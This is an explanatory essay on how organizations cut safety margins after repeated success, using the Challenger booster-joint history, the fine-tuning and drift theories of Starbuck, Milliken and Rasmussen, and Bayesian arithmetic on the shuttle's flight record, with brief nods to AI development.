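# Shrinking safety margins after success: rational experimentation or drift?

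## Safety margins, the Challenger booster joint and the argument in outline

A safety margin is the distance between the load a system carries and its limit, the load at which it fails. Organizations that run risky systems often begin with wide margins and cut them after repeated successes. Some see this as a sensible way to find out how much margin a system needs, and others see it as a slow slide toward an accident. The debate centers on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The same question arises for companies that release a series of increasingly capable artificial intelligence systems.

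If a full elevator car weighs 1,000 kilograms and its cable snaps at 8,000, the safety margin is 7,000 kilograms, though engineers more often give the ratio, a safety factor of eight. The margin shrinks when the owner lets more people into the car, which raises the load, or when the cable rusts, which lowers the limit. Passengers don't notice the margin shrinking, because a ride with 100 kilograms to spare feels just like a ride with 7,000. This is not much of a problem for elevator cables, because the manufacturer can find the limit by pulling samples apart on a bench. The problem is harder for a system whose limit nobody knows in advance and that can be fully tested only in real use.

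Safety margins have drawbacks. A thicker cable is heavier and more expensive, and it needs a bigger motor to hoist it. An owner who keeps the thick cable gives up the extra passengers it could have carried. On a spacecraft, a margin may add weight or expense, or delay launches.

The *Report to the President* (1986) by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident recounts that NASA was under pressure to cut costs from the start of the shuttle program. A fully reusable shuttle would have cost an estimated $10–13 billion to develop, and neither Congress nor the White House budget office liked the figure. In 1972 NASA settled on a design at about half that cost. It chose solid-fuel boosters, which it had never used to launch people, because they were cheaper to develop than liquid-fuel ones. The following year it gave the booster motor contract to Morton Thiokol, which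 NASA's own evaluators had ranked last of four bidders on design and development, and first on cost.

Some of the booster's margins were easy to measure. In 1977 Thiokol pressurized a motor case with water to about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The steel was strong enough, but the test also revealed a problem with the joints.

### The booster joint

Two solid rocket boosters helped lift the shuttle off the pad. Thiokol sent each booster's motor by rail from Utah in four segments, which were steel cylinders full of propellant. At the launch site, Kennedy Space Center in Florida, workers stacked the segments upright and closed the three "field joints" between them. Another joint, the nozzle joint, connected the motor to its exhaust nozzle. Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA center in Alabama that managed the boosters, had to conclude before every launch that all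 these joints would hold.

In a field joint, the rim of the upper segment (the tang) slid into a slot in the rim of the lower one (the clevis). Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the circumference in the gap between tang and clevis. Heat-resistant putty filled the space on the side facing the burning propellant. At ignition, the pressure was supposed to push the putty outward like a piston, compressing the air in front of it, and the air would press the primary O-ring into the gap and seal it. The secondary O-ring sat behind as a backup. Timing mattered a great deal because, within a fraction of a second, the pressure that seated the ring also strained the joint.

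Hot gas could burn away O-ring material, which is called erosion. It could also escape past the primary ring and leave soot in the grease behind it, which is called blow-by. A ring that has already sealed can still erode if a hole in the putty focuses a jet of gas on one spot, but a ring that has not yet sealed erodes much faster when gas flows around it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, described this second case to the Commission as a race between burning and sealing.

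Putty and a cushion of air were supposed to keep hot gas from touching the rubber O-rings, and the Commission found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected the gas to reach them. Lawrence Mulloy, who took over Marshall's booster project in November 1982, testified that as he understood it the original designers had anticipated no erosion. So when erosion appeared, there was no designed allowance to compare it with.

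The 1977 water test had already shown that pressure made the joint's tang and clevis bend away from each other, an effect the engineers called joint rotation. This opened the gap between them, which Thiokol had expected pressure to close. Marshall's engineers thought this would cause significant trouble, but Thiokol did not. Leon Ray of Marshall reported that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". In January 1978 he wrote a memo, signed by his superior John Miller, warning of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. A second memo followed a year later. The Commission could find no reply to either. Thicker shims and larger O-rings went into the joint, but its basic design stayed the same, and the shuttle first flew in April 1981.

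### The launch record

The table sets out the main events between the first damage to an O-ring in flight and the accident, as the Commission reconstructed them.

| Date | Flight or decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November 1981 | 2nd flight | Gas erodes 0.053 inch of a primary O-ring in a field joint, the first erosion in flight. Nobody raises it at the top-level readiness review for the next launch. |
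| 17 December 1982 | Reclassification | Marshall stops counting the secondary O-ring as a dependable backup. NASA headquarters waives the rule requiring one on 28 March 1983. |
| 24 January 1985 | 15th flight | The coldest launch to date, with the joints at 53°F. Gas passes the primary ring in two field joints and, for the first time, heat reaches a secondary ring. |
| 29 April 1985 | 17th flight | A primary ring in a nozzle joint loses 0.171 inch and never seals. The secondary ring loses 0.032 inch and holds. |
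| July 1985 | Launch constraint | Mulloy makes the nozzle damage a formal bar to launch, then waives the bar for six flights in a row. |
| 27 January 1986 | Teleconference | Thiokol's engineers advise against launching below 53°F. Thiokol's managers reverse the advice. |
| 28 January 1986 | 25th flight | With the joints at about 31°F, a field joint in the right booster leaks. Challenger breaks up 73 seconds after liftoff and its seven crew members die. |

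NASA classified parts by the effect of their failure. Failure of a category 1 or 1R part could destroy the vehicle, but only 1R parts had a backup. In 1982 Marshall moved the joint from 1R to 1 after tests persuaded its managers that joint rotation disabled the secondary ring once the motor reached 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure. The program's rules required a category 1 part to survive one failure, so the joint needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, the headquarters official who signed it, told the Commission that people in the program thought of the booster as "one of the least worrisome things we had". Several managers continued to treat the secondary ring as a backup in all but the worst cases, and Thiokol documents still listed the joint as 1R long after the change.

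Erosion returned on the tenth flight, in February 1984, and damaged both a field joint and a nozzle joint. This time Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could burn away at most 0.090 inch of an O-ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inch missing still sealed at about three times the pressure of the motor. On that basis NASA headquarters cleared the next flight, "accepting possibility of some O-ring gas impingement", although the joint's design had excluded any erosion.

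The size of the margin depended on which load one counted. When Robert Hotz, a member of the Commission, asked Mulloy for a figure, Mulloy said that a ring had sealed in tests with 0.125 inch gone and that the worst erosion in any field joint had been 0.053 inch, which he called a factor of two and a half. A member of the Commission's staff pointed out that the flight reviews had relied on the other pair of figures, 0.090 against 0.095, which leaves about 5 percent. Mulloy agreed. Hotz had also suggested to him that the standard for flight had risen along with the damage, so that when erosion exceeded the expected maximum, managers decided the joint could tolerate it. Mulloy accepted that too, for the case in which a primary ring had failed to seal.

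That case was the seventeenth flight, on which the primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inch, nearly twice the supposed maximum, because the calculation assumed that the ring would seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut who sat on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the analysis for the field joint was suspect as well. Mulloy answered that Marshall had traced the failure to the leak check before launch, in which technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they held. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing. Marshall therefore raised the pressure on the nozzle joints to 200, as it already had on the field joints. Mulloy put no launch constraint on the field joint.

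The air used in the stronger leak check blew holes in the putty, and these holes produced the jets that eroded the rings, as both NASA and Thiokol knew. Nozzle joints showed damage on 12 percent of flights when technicians tested them at 50 pounds and on 88 percent when they tested them at 200. Field joints were damaged less often, but the Commission's flight-by-flight table lists erosion, blow-by or heat marks in a field joint on six of the fifteen flights from February 1984 to January 1986, compared with one of the first nine flights. NASA and Thiokol accepted more frequent erosion in exchange for a better test of the seal.

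On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that if a field joint repeated what had happened in the nozzle joint, it was "a jump ball" whether it would hold, and that failure would mean loss of life. In August Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on the whole history of joint damage. They recommended faster work on a fix but concluded that it was safe to keep flying in the meantime if the joints passed the leak check and met a few other conditions. The Commission thought the history in that briefing was detailed enough to require a correction before the next flight. Thiokol set up a task force, but its members complained in October that they could not get the help they needed.

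The launch constraint did not delay any launches either. Mulloy explained that he understood a constraint to require him to present the data at each readiness review and show that the latest damage was within past experience, but not to stop launching. His superiors at the two levels above him did not know the constraint existed. In December 1985, at Marshall's request, Thiokol asked for the O-ring problems to be closed in the tracking system while work on them continued. On 23 January 1986 a clerical entry, which Mulloy called an error, marked them closed. As a result, the constraint did not come up as an open item in the review for the next flight.

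### The eve of launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F at the planned launch time the next morning, far below the 53°F of the coldest launch so far. This alarmed Thiokol's engineers in Utah, and by 8:45 that evening they were presenting their charts by telephone to NASA managers at Marshall and Kennedy.

They argued that cold would stiffen the rubber rings, and Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with a stiff ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The ring would take longer to move into place, while the joint would open as fast as ever, and by the time the primary ring failed the secondary might have lost contact too. Thiokol's own bench tests supported this argument. In tests that drew a surface away from a ring at roughly the speed of the joint, the ring kept contact at 100°F and lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had still not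 recovered when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes. In terms of the elevator cable, cold weather would leave the load unchanged but lower the limit by an amount that nobody on the call could state.

NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he could not. Somebody pointed out that a flight in October 1985 had shown blow-by at 75°F, so cold could hardly explain the difference between good and bad launches. Lund still recommended that the shuttle not fly below 53°F, the lowest temperature they had experience with. He later said, "we just don't know how much further we can go".

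George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. Under the new rule, he said, they might not fly until April. Joseph Kilminster, who ran the booster program at Thiokol, asked for five minutes off the line.

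The break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch until they saw that they were making no progress. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Around eleven o'clock Kilminster came back on the line, called the temperature data inconclusive and read out a recommendation to launch. Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening its people had tried and failed to prove that the motor would not work. He said he realized this only days later. Arnold Aldrich, the official who asked the mission team's final questions the next morning, heard nothing about the dispute.

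The participants had data relevant to the disagreement. The managers had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged joints, which show no pattern between 53°F and 75°F. The Commission added the flights without damage. Three of the twenty launches at 66°F or above had shown heat damage in a field joint, compared with all four launches at 63°F or below. (The boosters from one of the twenty sank before anyone could inspect them.) Neither NASA nor Thiokol had made the Commission's comparison.

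### The argument in steps

Richard Feynman, the physicist on the Commission, likened the pattern of decisions to Russian roulette. The shuttle flies with erosion and nothing happens, so people suppose that the risk is lower for the next flight, and standards can drop "a little bit because we got away with it last time". Feynman meant this as a criticism. But the same sequence can also be set out as a piece of reasoning in which each move has something to be said for it:

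1. Margins cost weight, money or output. An organization that can run its system safely with less margin is better off doing so.
2. Success suggests that the margin is larger than the job needs. When a system works time after time, the people who run it come to think failure less likely than they first feared.
3. Each cut is a test. The organization raises the load a little, or tolerates a somewhat weaker part, and sees whether the system still works. If the limit is unknown and nobody can find it on a bench, use is the one place to look for it.
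4. Each passed test licenses another. Whatever justified the first cut justifies the second, now with one more success behind it.
5. The organization finds the limit by crossing it. Up to that point the system has gone on working, so the first clear evidence of where the limit lies is the accident.

On this reading, the series could have ended in disaster without anyone being reckless or dishonest. The argument comes from Starbuck and Milliken's *Challenger* (1988), an article in the *Journal of Management Studies*. They use "fine-tuning" to mean adjusting a working system after success to make it cheaper or more productive. They argue that fine-tuning lowers the chance of success and continues until something serious breaks.

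The main rival account is cultural. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes the work of the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who argued in a 1996 book that people at NASA had come to accept as normal what was once a fault by their own standards. She called this process the normalization of deviance.

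## Fine-tuning: how success leads an organization to cut its margins

Starbuck and Milliken explain the Challenger accident by how people at NASA and its contractors learned from experience. Each successful flight changed engineers' and managers' beliefs about the chance that the next flight would succeed. How much a success should change those beliefs is debatable, and the paper considers three theories: past success has no effect on the chance of another success, lowers it, or raises it.

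### Three theories of past success

The theory that success changes nothing holds when people already know the odds and the results do not alter whatever produces them. A gambler who knows that a die is fair, for example, learns nothing about the next throw from the last ten. The shuttle met neither condition. Nobody knew the odds of a safe flight, and engineers and managers kept changing the boosters between flights, partly in response to how earlier flights had gone.

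One theory holds that success makes the next success less likely because people relax, or someone decides that the program employs more inspectors than it needs. Failure has the opposite effect, because people look for what broke and take more care. In NASA's early years, for example, many rockets and satellites failed. According to Johnson (2013), in *Success, Failure, and NASA Culture*, those failures in the 1950s and 1960s led engineers to develop processes and technologies that made further failures less likely. The theory applies when people take less care after successes and more after failures.

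The remaining theory is that success makes the next success more likely. One reason to believe it is that organizations improve with practice. The review *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) cites studies of aircraft factories in which the labor needed for each airframe fell as the total number built rose. The other reason is that when nobody knows how reliable a system is, a run of successes is some evidence that it is reliable.

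How far past success justifies cutting a safety margin depends on whether the system stays the same. *The Aviation Paradox* argues that jetliner makers learned how reliable their aircraft were by studying decades of service and working hard to avoid departing from the proven design. Showing that a fundamentally different airframe was equally safe would mean starting almost from the beginning. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), Boeing told regulators that a subsystem new to the 737 MAX-8 needed little further proof because it had worked on a military tanker, the KC-46. But the subsystem differed in important ways on the MAX-8, and pilots did not know about the differences. Fatal accidents followed, and the whole fleet was grounded for well over a year.

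NASA's managers acted on the theory that each success makes the next more likely. Mulloy relied on it on the eve of the launch when he cited the 24 successful flights. This was partly reasonable, since most of the shuttle stayed the same from one flight to the next. But the managers also used the record to justify changes, and a record of flights with one margin is weaker evidence about flights with a smaller margin.

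Starbuck and Milliken argue that past successes change decision-makers' beliefs about the chance of success, and that fine-tuning lowers the chance itself. Managers who believe that each success makes the next more likely cut the safety margin, which makes the next success less likely. Their confidence therefore rises while the system becomes more dangerous. So two theories that look like opposites can both be right about the same program, one about what managers believe and the other about the actual chance of success.

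### Engineers, managers and the unused margin

Two groups with different responsibilities keep the process going. Engineers have to make sure that the system works, so they add margin when they do not know the load or the strength of a part exactly. Managers have to deliver flights and payload within a budget, so they look for efficiency and see the extra strength as capacity that has been paid for but is not being used. Starbuck and Milliken describe the two sets of goals as partially inconsistent. The goals also overlap, since both groups want a shuttle that is light enough to fly and neither wants to lose one.

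Each success strengthens the managers' case for cutting margins. A margin is needed only when the load is higher or the part weaker than expected, so the rest of the time it looks like waste. Suppose an engineer designs a part for three times the expected load because she doubts the load estimate. After 50 uneventful uses, a manager can reasonably ask why the part is so heavy. The manager can now point to 50 successes, while the engineer can answer only that a higher load might still come, which was equally true before the first use.

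NASA's way of assessing reliability made this imbalance worse. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* describes an agency that relied on sound design instead of numerical risk analysis, and a bad early experience with such analysis had strengthened that preference. An engineer with doubts about a part therefore had no accepted figure to set against the number of successful launches. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern about cold O-rings, it was asking for something the program did not usually produce.

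Levitt and March offer several reasons why organizations read too much into success. Leaders tend to credit successes to their own actions and blame failures on other people or outside forces. Firms promote managers who have had good results, some of them due to luck, and those managers then overestimate how well they can control risk. Organizations also distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either. For example, a flight that returned with a scorched O-ring counted as a success, as did a flight that returned with a clean one.

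Levitt and March call it superstitious learning when people feel sure of a lesson but are wrong about how their actions led to the result. They expect it in very good times, when only an exceptionally bad routine would lead to failure. A wide safety margin creates the same conditions. A joint with plenty of strength in reserve will hold whether workers assemble it carefully or carelessly, and the organization will grow attached to whichever way it happened to use. The lesson becomes dangerous when the margin shrinks, because careful assembly has begun to matter and nobody has seen any evidence that it does.

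### Acclimatization

Starbuck and Milliken also treat gradual acclimatization, or getting used to things, as an influence on belief separate from the successes themselves. Someone who infers from ten good flights that the joint is strong might withdraw that inference if an engineer pointed out a flaw, whereas someone who has acclimatized no longer notices that there is anything to infer. The first burned ring surprised people, but they came to treat later ones as measurements to compare with earlier ones.

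The readiness reviews encouraged this by asking whether the latest damage fell within past experience. That standard can loosen but never tighten, because the worst damage so far can only stay the same or increase. Each flight with worse damage that ends well widens the range that will count as familiar on the next. Levitt and March observe that organizations commonly set their targets by some moving average of their recent performance. An organization that judges damage the same way will find almost any current condition close to normal.

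Another of Starbuck and Milliken's examples is the long list of parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Engineer on Disk's *Case Studies In Failure*, a teaching text for engineers, puts the number of these category 1 items at about 700, including the booster joint. The category was meant to mark parts that needed special attention, but a manager could hardly give special attention to 700 parts, and the shuttle had flown safely with all of them. A waiver for one more item would not have alarmed anyone who had worked with the list for years.

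### Experiments with too many variables

Starbuck and Milliken call fine-tuning "real-life experimentation in the face of uncertainty". For example, NASA and Thiokol made the shuttle's booster motors lighter and increased their thrust so the shuttle could carry more. Engineers could calculate part of the effect beforehand, but not whether a joint that already behaved unexpectedly would withstand the new conditions, which they found out by flying. Both changes cut the margin, because thinner steel lowers the load a motor can withstand and higher pressure inside the motor raises the load on it.

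In a laboratory, an experimenter would change one thing at a time, hold the rest steady, repeat the test and continue until a specimen broke. None of this happens in fine-tuning. Many small changes arrive together because many teams are each improving their own part of the system. Conditions such as the weather also vary. The system has people in it, and nobody wants it to break.

Field joints began to show damage more often in 1984 and 1985. By then the boosters differed from the earliest ones in several ways, each of which could have contributed. A lighter case might bend more, a more powerful motor might open the joint wider, and the stronger leak check blew holes in the putty. The flight record alone was not enough to determine how much each change had added to the damage, and the cold on some launch days made this even harder.

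Even a patient investigator would struggle to test every combination of changes in flight. Ten changes that a team can either make or leave out allow 1,024 combinations, and the shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. Engineers use physics and bench tests to narrow the possibilities, so they do not need to try every combination.

Success makes it even harder to tell which change mattered. Suppose an organization makes four changes before its next run, three of them harmless and the fourth using up most of the margin. If the run succeeds, people count all four changes as having passed and start the next round of improvements from there. Each inference is reasonable on its own, but a successful run now counts in favor of the most dangerous change. If no part was damaged, people have no reason to investigate further.

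The effect of a small change is also harder to detect than that of a large one, because it is hidden by the ordinary variation between flights. But a single large change could cross the limit in one step, which is the reason for preferring small ones.

Starbuck and Milliken think fine-tuning continues until a serious failure occurs, because clean runs encourage the next cut, ambiguous damage does not discourage it, and people become used to the damage. Nobody can count a serious failure as a success, and after one the burden of proof shifts to the managers, who have to show that a thinner margin is safe. IEEE Spectrum reports that after Challenger, NASA redesigned the booster joint and other high-risk subsystems and reassessed its critical items.

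### Rasmussen's boundary

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, came to a similar view by studying industrial accidents. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries: economic failure, unmanageable workload, and the limit of acceptable performance, beyond which accidents happen. Management pressure for efficiency pushes work away from economic failure, and people's preference for less effort pushes it away from overwork. Both push it toward the boundary where accidents happen. Within the space, people keep trying out small improvements, and Rasmussen compares their movements to Brownian motion, the random jostling of particles in a fluid.

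In this account, work would move toward the boundary even if past success changed nobody's estimate of the risk, because people face pressure to reduce cost and effort every day and accidents are rare. Starbuck and Milliken's explanation, by contrast, depends on successes changing people's minds. Better analysis of the flight record might stop a process driven by mistaken belief, but an organization under pressure to reduce cost and effort could understand its risks perfectly well and still move toward the boundary unless something countered that pressure.

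Rasmussen also describes the process as involving more people. In his analysis of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, he traces the accident back to separate departments and outside firms. A shipyard had added equipment to the vessel, trucks arrived overloaded, and the company carried too many passengers, all of which made the ship less stable. Schedules also put the crew under time pressure, and they changed how they docked. Each decision-maker was trying to cut costs in one place, and none could judge the state of the ship's defenses, because that depended on what the others had done.

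The Challenger case fits Rasmussen's account less neatly. The booster joint had a responsible manager, a file of damage reports and a formal review before each flight, so identifiable people decided at particular moments to accept a smaller margin. In his field studies, Rasmussen found it difficult to pick out separate decisions from the flow of ordinary work. Starbuck and Milliken's account suits organizations that keep records of their successes and argue from them, while Rasmussen's covers the many places where nobody keeps such records.

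Rasmussen's figure includes one opposing force, a "counter gradient" from campaigns for safety culture. These campaigns move the point at which people feel they are getting too close to the real boundary, and the distance between the two is their margin for error. But Rasmussen is cautious about fixes, because he and his colleagues often found that people adapted to a local safety improvement in ways that cancelled it.

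Rasmussen does not calculate anything from the figure, but a simple random walk shows how much depends on the force pushing back. Suppose an organization starts ten steps from the limit, and can move no farther away without running out of money. Every month it takes one step toward the limit or one step away, except that at the farthest point a step away leaves it where it is. The average time until it reaches the limit depends on the mix of steps:

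| Share of steps toward the limit | Average time to reach it |
|---|---|
| 60 percent | about 40 months |
| 50 percent | about 110 months |
| 40 percent | about 800 months |

All three organizations eventually reach the limit if they run forever. But one lasts a little over three years and another about 67, which is longer than most industrial systems stay in service. The claim that margins shrink until something breaks could be true of both and still leave out how long each will last, which is what their owners most want to know.

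### Does something have to break?

Starbuck and Milliken claim that only a serious failure ends fine-tuning. Rasmussen makes a weaker claim, that under strong pressures work will "very likely" migrate toward the boundary, which leaves open whether the work crosses it.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued for a different kind of inevitability. According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026), he held that catastrophic failure is built into the structure of systems that are complex and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly to others. Such accidents can happen without anyone cutting a margin, whereas the failures Starbuck and Milliken describe depend on those cuts. An organization could therefore avoid the failures they describe by stopping the cuts, which raises the question of whether organizations ever do.

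Their paper gives good support to a limited version of the claim, that success by itself never gives an organization a reason to stop cutting its margins. The stronger claim, that the cuts continue until a failure, also assumes that nothing else interrupts them, and a single case is thin evidence for that. People study Challenger because it ended in disaster. If an organization had cut its margins for ten years and then stopped without an accident, no presidential commission would have investigated it.

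Two safety researchers raise this objection more generally. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a teaching page on industrial risk, quotes Sidney Dekker's remark that there may be as many departures from procedure before safe outcomes as before accidents. Investigators who start from an accident will always find some departures. Erik Hollnagel goes further, saying that variation in how people work normally produces a "drift to success" as they learn to handle uncertainty. The objection is weaker against Starbuck and Milliken than against accounts that treat any broken rule as a symptom of drift. Starbuck and Milliken are concerned with shrinking margins, and a worker who departs from a bad procedure may well be widening the margin.

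An organization that cut its margins after successes and then stopped because of evidence short of a serious failure would count against these accounts. There are reasons to expect such cases. *Rasmussen and practical drift* names alert operating staff, a safety department and an effective regulator as possible counterweights. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) summarizes research on high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous systems with fewer accidents than Perrow's theory would suggest and resist the gradual separation of practice from procedure. Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies system safety, agrees that systems tend to migrate toward higher risk. But in the lesson quoted by *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she calls the migration predictable, and she thinks that designers can prevent it and that operators can detect it by watching leading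 indicators, which are measurements that worsen before an accident happens.

Such signs can reach people outside the organization, as they did at the Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut, which came under heavy pressure to cut costs in the 1980s. *Striving for safety* describes how workers felt pushed to operate closer to the safety margins, maintenance backlogs grew, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received about 50 allegations a year from employees. Whatever the plant's output, the people on the plant floor did not see the cuts as a success. This partly fits Levitt and March's account, in which groups that opposed a policy judge its results more harshly than its sponsors do, and new leaders judge the past more harshly than the leaders they replace. The process Starbuck and Milliken describe runs most smoothly where such people are absent or cannot interrupt it.

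"Serious failure" is also hard to define. If a burned O-ring that nearly leaked had persuaded NASA to ground the shuttle, a defender of the theory could call the burned ring a serious failure and count the case in its favor. An organization that has been cutting margins for 30 years without harm might not have reached its limit yet. Testing the claim would require deciding in advance what damage counts as serious and how long to wait for a failure.

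The loss of Columbia supports the pessimists on a related point. After Challenger, NASA restored margins and changed how it handled the booster joint, but *Rasmussen and practical drift* notes that major accidents tend to restore margins only for a time. Foam then broke off another part of the shuttle, the external tank, on flight after flight. The design did not allow for this, but people at NASA came to treat it as a maintenance matter. In 2003 foam struck Columbia during launch and damaged its heat protection, and the shuttle burned up on re-entry.

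## What a run of successes says about the chance of failure

When Mulloy objected to delaying Challenger's launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle. We can partly calculate how much that record should have reassured him.

### Twenty-four successes

The simplest calculation assumes that every flight has the same unknown chance *p* of ending in disaster. It also needs a prior, the probabilities someone assigns to the possible values of *p* before seeing any results. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

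A system with failure chance *p* gets through 24 flights with probability (1 − *p*)^24. Each possible value of *p* therefore loses weight according to how poorly it predicts the record. A failure chance of 1 percent keeps 79 percent of its original weight, 10 percent keeps 8 percent, and 50 percent keeps about one part in 17 million. Averaging *p* over the remaining weights gives the chance that the next flight fails:

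1 / (24 + 2) = 1/26, or about 3.8 percent

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the rule of succession in the eighteenth century. Under this rule, the chance of failure after *n* successes and no failures is 1/(*n* + 2), as if the record held one extra success and one extra failure.

If the chance of a shuttle breaking up on any one flight, *p*, were about 11.7 percent, the program would still have had a one in twenty chance of completing its first 24 flights without a breakup. This value of *p* comes from solving (1 − *p*)^24 = 0.05. Statisticians call it the 95 percent upper bound, and calculating it requires no prior.

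Laplace's figure depends on its uniform prior, which is odd for a spacecraft because it implies an even chance that the first flight fails, and nobody at NASA believed that. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives an estimate of 2 percent from the same 24 flights.

The history of other rockets offered a less arbitrary starting point. Feynman reported in *Personal observations on the reliability of the Shuttle*, his appendix to the Commission's report, that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 25. He thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature designs, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. Each shuttle launch used two boosters, so 24 flights meant 48 successful firings. With a failure rate of 1 in 50, 48 successes in a row would happen 38 percent of the time, so the shuttle's record was compatible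 with ordinary rocket reliability.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

Feynman found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, he noted, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The successful flights favored management's estimate, but only slightly. Suppose someone in 1981 thought the two figures equally likely to be right and considered no others. Under Bayes' rule, they would multiply their belief in each figure by the chance of those successful flights if that figure were right, then rescale the results to add up to 100 percent.

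| | Engineers' figure | Management's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a flight fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Belief before the first flight | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of 24 successes | 0.99^24 = 78.6% | 0.99999^24 = 99.98% |
| Belief multiplied by that chance | 39.3% | 49.99% |
| Belief after 24 successes | 44% | 56% |

After the 24 successful flights, belief in the engineers' figure falls from 50 to 44 percent. The overall chance of losing the next flight, averaged over both figures, falls from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 227. So the theory that past success makes future success more likely holds here, but those flights justify very little extra confidence. It would take about 294 successes in a row, twelve times the number NASA had, for belief in the engineers' figure to fall to 5 percent.

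A single failure has far more effect, because it is a thousand times more likely under the engineers' figure than under management's. Losing the 25th flight would raise belief in the engineers' figure from 44 percent to 99.9 percent.

The arithmetic also makes it unlikely that the flight record convinced management. IEEE Spectrum traces the numbers to safety studies for the Galileo mission to Jupiter, which was to carry plutonium aboard a shuttle. According to the earliest study, other solid-fuel rockets had failed between 1 time in 59 and 1 time in 34. The committee overseeing the contract judged that the shuttle's boosters would be better and settled on 1 in 1,000 for each, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. In 1983 a second contractor, Teledyne, criticized this for disregarding the data and estimated about 1 in 100. In 1985 NASA's Johnson Space Center gave a fracture of the booster's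 case or joints a rating that corresponded to 1 in 100,000.

Five weeks after the accident, NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a congressional committee that the actual risk would be 1 in 100,000, "and that is our design objective". He was treating a target as an estimate. If confidence that high came from the design, the successful flights mainly kept people from questioning it. This complicates Starbuck and Milliken's account, in which repeated success produces the confidence.

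### What a success can hide

The table records only whether the shuttle came back. Feynman pointed out that if the true risk were 1 in 100,000, engineers would see only perfect flights, whereas a much higher risk would cause troubles and near failures within a reasonable number of trials. NASA had seen such troubles, so counting those flights simply as successes ignored the most useful part of the record.

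Suppose hot gas is four times as likely to reach a backup O-ring on a shuttle with a 1 in 100 risk as on one with a 1 in 100,000 risk. One such flight would raise belief in the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 from 44 to 76 percent, and it would take about 138 clean flights to cancel that increase. The factor of four is only a guess, and an engineer could argue for a higher or lower one.

NASA's managers drew the opposite conclusion from the damage. Gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius, and in an experiment a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load. That bridge has no safety factor, because its designers did not intend the beam to crack. The uncracked two-thirds would be reassuring only if engineers knew why the crack stopped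 there, and NASA's engineers did not know why the erosion varied from flight to flight.

He found similar reasoning about the shuttle's main engines, where blades in a fuel pump's turbine tended to crack. Under the original rule, NASA certified a part for a given running time if two samples had each run twice as long without failing. The earliest cracks appeared at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA then made 1,375 seconds the limit. Defenders of the limit called it conservative, since one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks and half of that was 1,900. But two other turbines that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. About two-thirds of the blade sets tested beyond 1,375 seconds had cracks. NASA also argued that a cracked blade was not a failure unless it broke, and by that definition no engine had failed.

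A run of successes can grow without any gain in reliability if people choose which trials to count or loosen the definition of failure. In either case, the rule of succession gives a wrong answer, because it works only when every trial is counted and the definition of failure stays the same.

### When flights are not alike

The calculations so far also assume that every flight has the same chance of failing, but the shuttle was probably getting safer in some respects. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that advises the US government on space systems, studied more than 800 American and European launches and found that reliability improves as engineers discover and correct faults in design and manufacturing. Feynman saw this in the main engines, which had failed seriously perhaps 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that there would be at least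 one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which is a chance of 1 in 500 for each engine on each mission.

Experience can also fade. *Competition, Procurement and Learning-by-Doing in the Space Launch Industry* (Su, Yang and Sweeting, 2026) uses an economic model in which each rocket family gains know-how with every launch and loses some of it over time. If so, an old success is weaker evidence about the current chance of failure than a recent one.

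Changes in load more directly limit what past successes show. Challenger's engines were to run at 104 percent of their rated power for most of their burn, as on earlier flights, and NASA planned to use 109 percent for heavier payloads later. Material data suggested that turbine blades would crack in about half the time at 109 percent. A success at 104 percent is therefore weaker evidence about a flight at 109 percent than about another at 104 percent. Estimating how much weaker requires knowledge of the physics that the flight record does not provide.

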